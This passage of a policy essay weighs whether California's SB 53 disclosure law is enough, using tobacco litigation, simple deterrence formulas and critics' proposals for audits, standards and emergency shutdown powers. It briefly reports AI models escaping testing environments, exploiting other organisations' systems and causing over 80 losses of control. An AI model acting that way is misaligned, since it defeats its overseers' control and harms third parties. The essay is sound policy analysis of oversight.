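A court can also force a company to reveal information that no disclosure law made it publish. In January 1954, American cigarette makers placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health above every other business consideration. In 1963, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, one of those companies, wrote privately that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

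Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, and for four decades the companies paid them no damages. Then a paralegal leaked thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files, and state governments began suing too. Minnesota's lawyers obtained tens of millions of pages from the industry. In 1998 the companies settled with Minnesota and then agreed to pay 46 other states about $206 billion over 25 years.

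This history counts against the view that accountability requires a disclosure law, since courts held the companies to account using documents the companies had tried to hide. California is using a similar power against OpenAI, and the state's questioning brought out the company's count of more than 80 losses of control.

But the tobacco companies answered for their conduct more than 40 years after the advertisement, when smoking was killing over 400,000 Americans a year. The delay also weakens deterrence. Let r be the annual rate at which a company discounts future money, and t the number of years before it pays. A possible judgment of size S, with probability p, then outweighs a gain of G only when

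p × S ÷ (1 + r)^t > G

Suppose Larkmoor would gain $6 million from releasing a model early and thinks there is a 10% chance that a court will eventually order it to pay $100 million. If the judgment came immediately, its expected cost would be $10 million and Larkmoor would wait. If it came ten years later, and Larkmoor discounted future money at 10% a year, the expected cost would fall to $10 million ÷ 2.59 = $3.9 million, and Larkmoor would release the model. Its managers might care even less about the judgment, since many of them would have left by then.

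A lawsuit also can't do much about a harm too large for the company to pay for. Earlier information therefore matters more for preventing harm than for assigning blame afterwards. The experts interviewed for San Francisco Public Press' *California pushes AI regulation as experts reveal looming dangers* cite tobacco as a warning about the harm delay can cause.

Tobacco also shows how compulsory disclosure can protect a company. From 1966, federal law required a health warning on cigarette packets. Tobacco companies then told juries that smokers had known the risk, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal labelling law barred some claims that the companies had failed to warn people. SB 53 avoids this problem by preserving other legal remedies. A federal law that replaced state rules with a duty to publish a safety plan could protect AI companies in the same way.

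### What the critics think is missing

People who call transparency insufficient have different remedies in mind. Some of them have little to do with punishment.

#### Someone to check the claims

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the tobacco case that "transparency alone is insufficient". Companies can distort what the public believes even when the evidence is available, so someone independent has to check the companies' claims.

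The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted this passage in its November 2025 memo, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The group predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came about in much this way.

Larger fines can replace some of the missing checks, but only up to a point. Let S be the fine for a breach, F the additional fine for lying about it, and d the chance that someone catches the lie. An honest report costs Larkmoor S, while a false one costs it d × (S + F) on average. Honesty is cheaper when

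F > S × (1 − d) ÷ d

If the fine for the breach is $10 million and the chance of detection is 30%, the fine for lying has to exceed $23.3 million to deter lying. If the chance of detection is 5%, it has to exceed $190 million, and if nobody ever checks, no fine is large enough. Raising only the fine for the breach increases the incentive to lie. With a $50 million fine for the breach and a 30% chance of detection, the fine for lying would have to exceed $116.7 million.

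Auditors can have conflicts of interest. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's new law on auditors, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluation group METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Larger fines for developers might increase that pressure, because the client would have more to lose from a bad report. Having the state assign the auditors, as California's expert panel suggested in November 2026, would address the conflict more directly.

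Support for verification extends beyond people who want tough regulation. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a licensing agency for AI because he thinks no single body could handle such a wide range of risks and that it would concentrate too much power. But in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he also rejects leaving the industry alone and wants the private sector to do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

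#### A standard to check them against

Verification alone would leave Larkmoor's poor plan in place. In a memo, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 allows a large developer to say that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The group adds that SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model it has already released, though the company's own framework might.

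A fine cannot fill this gap by itself. If SB 53's maximum fine rose from $1 million to $1 billion, Larkmoor would have a strong reason to complete the afternoon of testing it promised, but also a reason to promise only an hour next time. Larkmoor could ignore a minimum standard that carried no penalty, so legislators who want a better plan need both a standard and a penalty.

The memo presented New York's RAISE Act as a better model because the version legislators passed would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Hochul's amendment of March 2026 then brought the act close to California's law, so it no longer illustrates the alternative.

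#### Revision and emergency powers

The memo also calls for a way to keep the law up to date. Larger fines don't help with this, and could make an outdated rule more harmful because companies would take it more seriously. The problem is less pressing in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, than in Congress, which can take years to amend a law that everyone agrees needs changing. For that reason, the memo proposes letting a federal agency change which models and incidents the law covers.

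Its remaining request is for emergency powers. A fine comes after the event, so it can't stop a catastrophe that a model is about to cause. California's November recommendations would let officials order a developer to halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court.

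Such an order would be less like a punishment than an evacuation, which a fire department can order even if the building's owner has followed every safety rule. A sanction would matter mainly if the developer disobeyed the order. Officials would also need timely information to use this power, because a shutdown would come too late if they learned of the danger from a report 15 days later.

#### Understanding what the documents reveal

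Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, question the assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. One of their examples is Google's photo app, which labelled pictures of Black people with the name of an animal. Engineers with complete access to the system could not say precisely where the problem arose. Ananny and Crawford also warn that a company can hide important facts among many trivial ones, and that a description of a changing system soon goes out of date.

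This criticism applies most strongly to demands that companies publish their code or data. SB 53 mainly requires companies to report their conduct, and readers don't need to understand neural networks to recognize that an afternoon is a short time. Test results are harder to interpret. If Larkmoor reports that its model answered 12% of the questions on a biological weapons test correctly, the model may lack the knowledge, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. A fine can't make Larkmoor disclose something it doesn't know, but the law could make ignorance count against the company by requiring it to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it.

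Ananny and Crawford also observe that transparency can be "disconnected from power". Shaming people works only if they are vulnerable to exposure, and some are not. A sanction helps most directly with this problem, because it gives someone power over a company that doesn't care what its critics think.

| What is missing | Who points it out | Would larger fines supply it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
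| Verification | Bommasani and colleagues, Americans for Responsible Innovation | Only in part | Independent people with access and the skill to use it |
| Minimum standards | Americans for Responsible Innovation | No, but a standard needs a penalty to have much force | A rule that the developer didn't write |
| A way to update the law | Americans for Responsible Innovation | No | An agency with power to revise the rules, or an attentive legislature |
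| Emergency powers | Americans for Responsible Innovation | No, except to make developers obey | Authority to order a halt, and early warning |
| Understanding | Ananny and Crawford | No | Research, better tests and expert readers |
| Power over the company | Ananny and Crawford | Yes | An official willing to use it |

A legislator who hears that a law "lacks teeth" might therefore ask which row the speaker means. Increasing SB 53's fines tenfold would help a lot with the last row but little with the others.

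### The case for starting with disclosure

The best defence of SB 53 is that most of these criticisms are right, but that meeting them now would require too much too soon. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law is meant to ease the dilemma by collecting evidence in the meantime. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

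If a legislature had required every developer in 2025 to run a particular set of 200 biology questions before releasing a model, the questions might be uninformative a year later, yet companies would still have to spend time on them. Worse, a developer such as Larkmoor could cite its passing score in court as proof that it had been careful. Under a disclosure law, each company uses the tests it thinks best, and officials can compare them before deciding which ones to require.

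Disclosure also has fairly little downside if the danger turns out to be small. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress make this part of their test for good policy in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, looking for measures that would have little downside even if the risks they have in mind proved unlikely. The first group on their list would give the government and the public a clearer view of how companies automate AI research.

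A simple calculation brings out how much the argument depends on speed and on somebody reading the evidence. Suppose that a good safety rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year, while a bad one would prevent nothing and waste $50 million a year. Legislators look ten years ahead. A rule written today has a 40% chance of being bad, and one written with the help of good evidence has a 15% chance. If e is the chance that the rule is bad, its expected benefit each year is

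(1 − e) × $100 million − e × $50 million

which comes to $40 million for a rule written today and $77.5 million for one based on good evidence. For simplicity, disclosure prevents no harm by itself.

| What legislators do | Expected benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Write a strict rule now and never change it | $400 million |
| Require disclosure for one year, then use the evidence to write a rule | $697.5 million |
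| Require disclosure for one year, then ignore the evidence and write the same rule | $360 million |
| Require disclosure for five years, then use the evidence to write a rule | $387.5 million |
| Write a strict rule now, collect the same evidence and correct the rule after a year | $737.5 million |

With these invented figures, a year of disclosure is well worth the wait if legislators use what they learn, but harmful if they don't. Five years is too long even if they use the information.

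The last row is the hardest for defenders to answer. Starting with disclosure is better than starting with a strict rule only if the strict rule would be hard to correct. That is a serious concern in Congress but less of one in California, where legislators could set a minimum standard and disclosure duties together and revise both the following year. Defenders could answer that even in California, a rule is hard to repeal once companies, auditors and lawyers have built their businesses around it.

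Bommasani and colleagues also argue, using the early internet as a case study, that early design choices by engineers or policymakers can set a technology's path for a long time. A state that spends three years collecting reports may therefore find that companies have meanwhile built their testing, contracts and data centres around weak safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues count predictions and simulations as good evidence, along with harms that have already happened, so a legislature need not wait for a disaster before it acts.

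Disclosure laws can also be premature, because legislators have to decide in advance what companies must report. California's definition of a reportable loss of control probably did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. This omission supports the defenders' view that legislators are bad at predicting what AI will do, and it means that a disclosure law can miss the evidence it was written to collect.

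Another weak point in the Carnegie report is the "verify" half of its slogan. The report describes SB 53's approach as empowering government bodies to verify what companies say. But the statute gives officials rather few means of doing this, and much of the verification is still to come. For now, officials depend largely on the Attorney General's older power to investigate.

Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that officials learn enough about serious incidents. Some of their contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law's future. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, where an understanding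 of the filings should be useful.

### What would show that officials are using the evidence?

Defenders made their prediction early enough for a fair test. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), published two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, presented the law as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". In February 2026, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it was too soon to judge its effects (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). That was reasonable when the law had been in effect for a month. But an argument for gathering evidence first still needs a date by which someone will use that evidence, because without one it justifies never going beyond transparency.

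In November 2026, less than fourteen months after signing SB 53, Newsom recommended minimum standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. The memo by Americans for Responsible Innovation had listed all three among SB 53's omissions. At first sight, disclosure in California seemed not to have become the permanent substitute for stricter rules that critics had feared.

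But there is less evidence for the defence's prediction that companies' disclosures will help legislators write the stricter rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) attributes the timing to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems. So much of the pressure for new rules comes from incidents that would have happened without SB 53.

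Companies' filings may have influenced the recommendations out of public view. The Office of Emergency Services advised on those recommendations, but outsiders can't tell whether it used the incident reports, just as depositors couldn't tell what the examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank.

According to CalMatters, one of the panel's recommendations is that developers report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Officials who have been receiving reports for most of a year should know how many arrived near the deadline and what they could have done with an earlier warning. If they recommended 48 hours because of that record, SB 53 produced evidence for a better rule, as its defenders promised. But they could have reached the same conclusion without the law if they were only reacting to a summer of alarming news.

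SB 53 sets some useful dates of its own. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. The Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law each year (Governor of California, 2025). Because the law covers so few companies, the anonymous totals may not be very informative. A legislator would learn little from a count of four incidents, but a description of how the safeguards failed in each one might change her vote.

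California could replace much of SB 53 before the first annual reports on the evidence it produced come out, so legislators may have to vote without them. On 23 November, Governor Newsom said that his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

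Acting before further study might still be the right decision. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of developing their successors by summer 2027, and that any rules to slow this down have to be in place within nine months at most. Anyone who shares his timetable should put little weight on a year of further study, but others can apply a slower test.

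| By when | What would show that officials are using the evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The vote on the new bill | Legislative analyses cite particular safety plans, test results or incident reports | They rely only on news stories and the OpenAI lawsuit |
| Spring 2027 | The first annual reports describe failures that the press had not covered | They contain only totals |
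| End of 2027 | Officials have changed a definition, opened a case or dropped a proposed rule because of something a company disclosed | Nobody can trace a single decision to a disclosure |

Dropping a rule belongs in the table because good evidence sometimes shows that a rule is unnecessary. The end of 2027 is a reasonable final deadline because SB 53 will then have been in force for two years. If the five companies counted by the San Francisco Public Press all report quarterly on the risks from their internal use of AI, officials will have received about 40 summaries of those risks alone. Illinois's audit requirement will also begin to produce evidence in January 2028, which will make it harder to tell what legislators learned from each law.

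Legislators could make the test much easier to apply by requiring the Department of Technology to state which kind of company disclosure, if any, supported each change it recommends. The department could do this without revealing a trade secret or naming a company. If it wrote "none" beside every recommendation, legislators would know that nobody was using the reports they collected.
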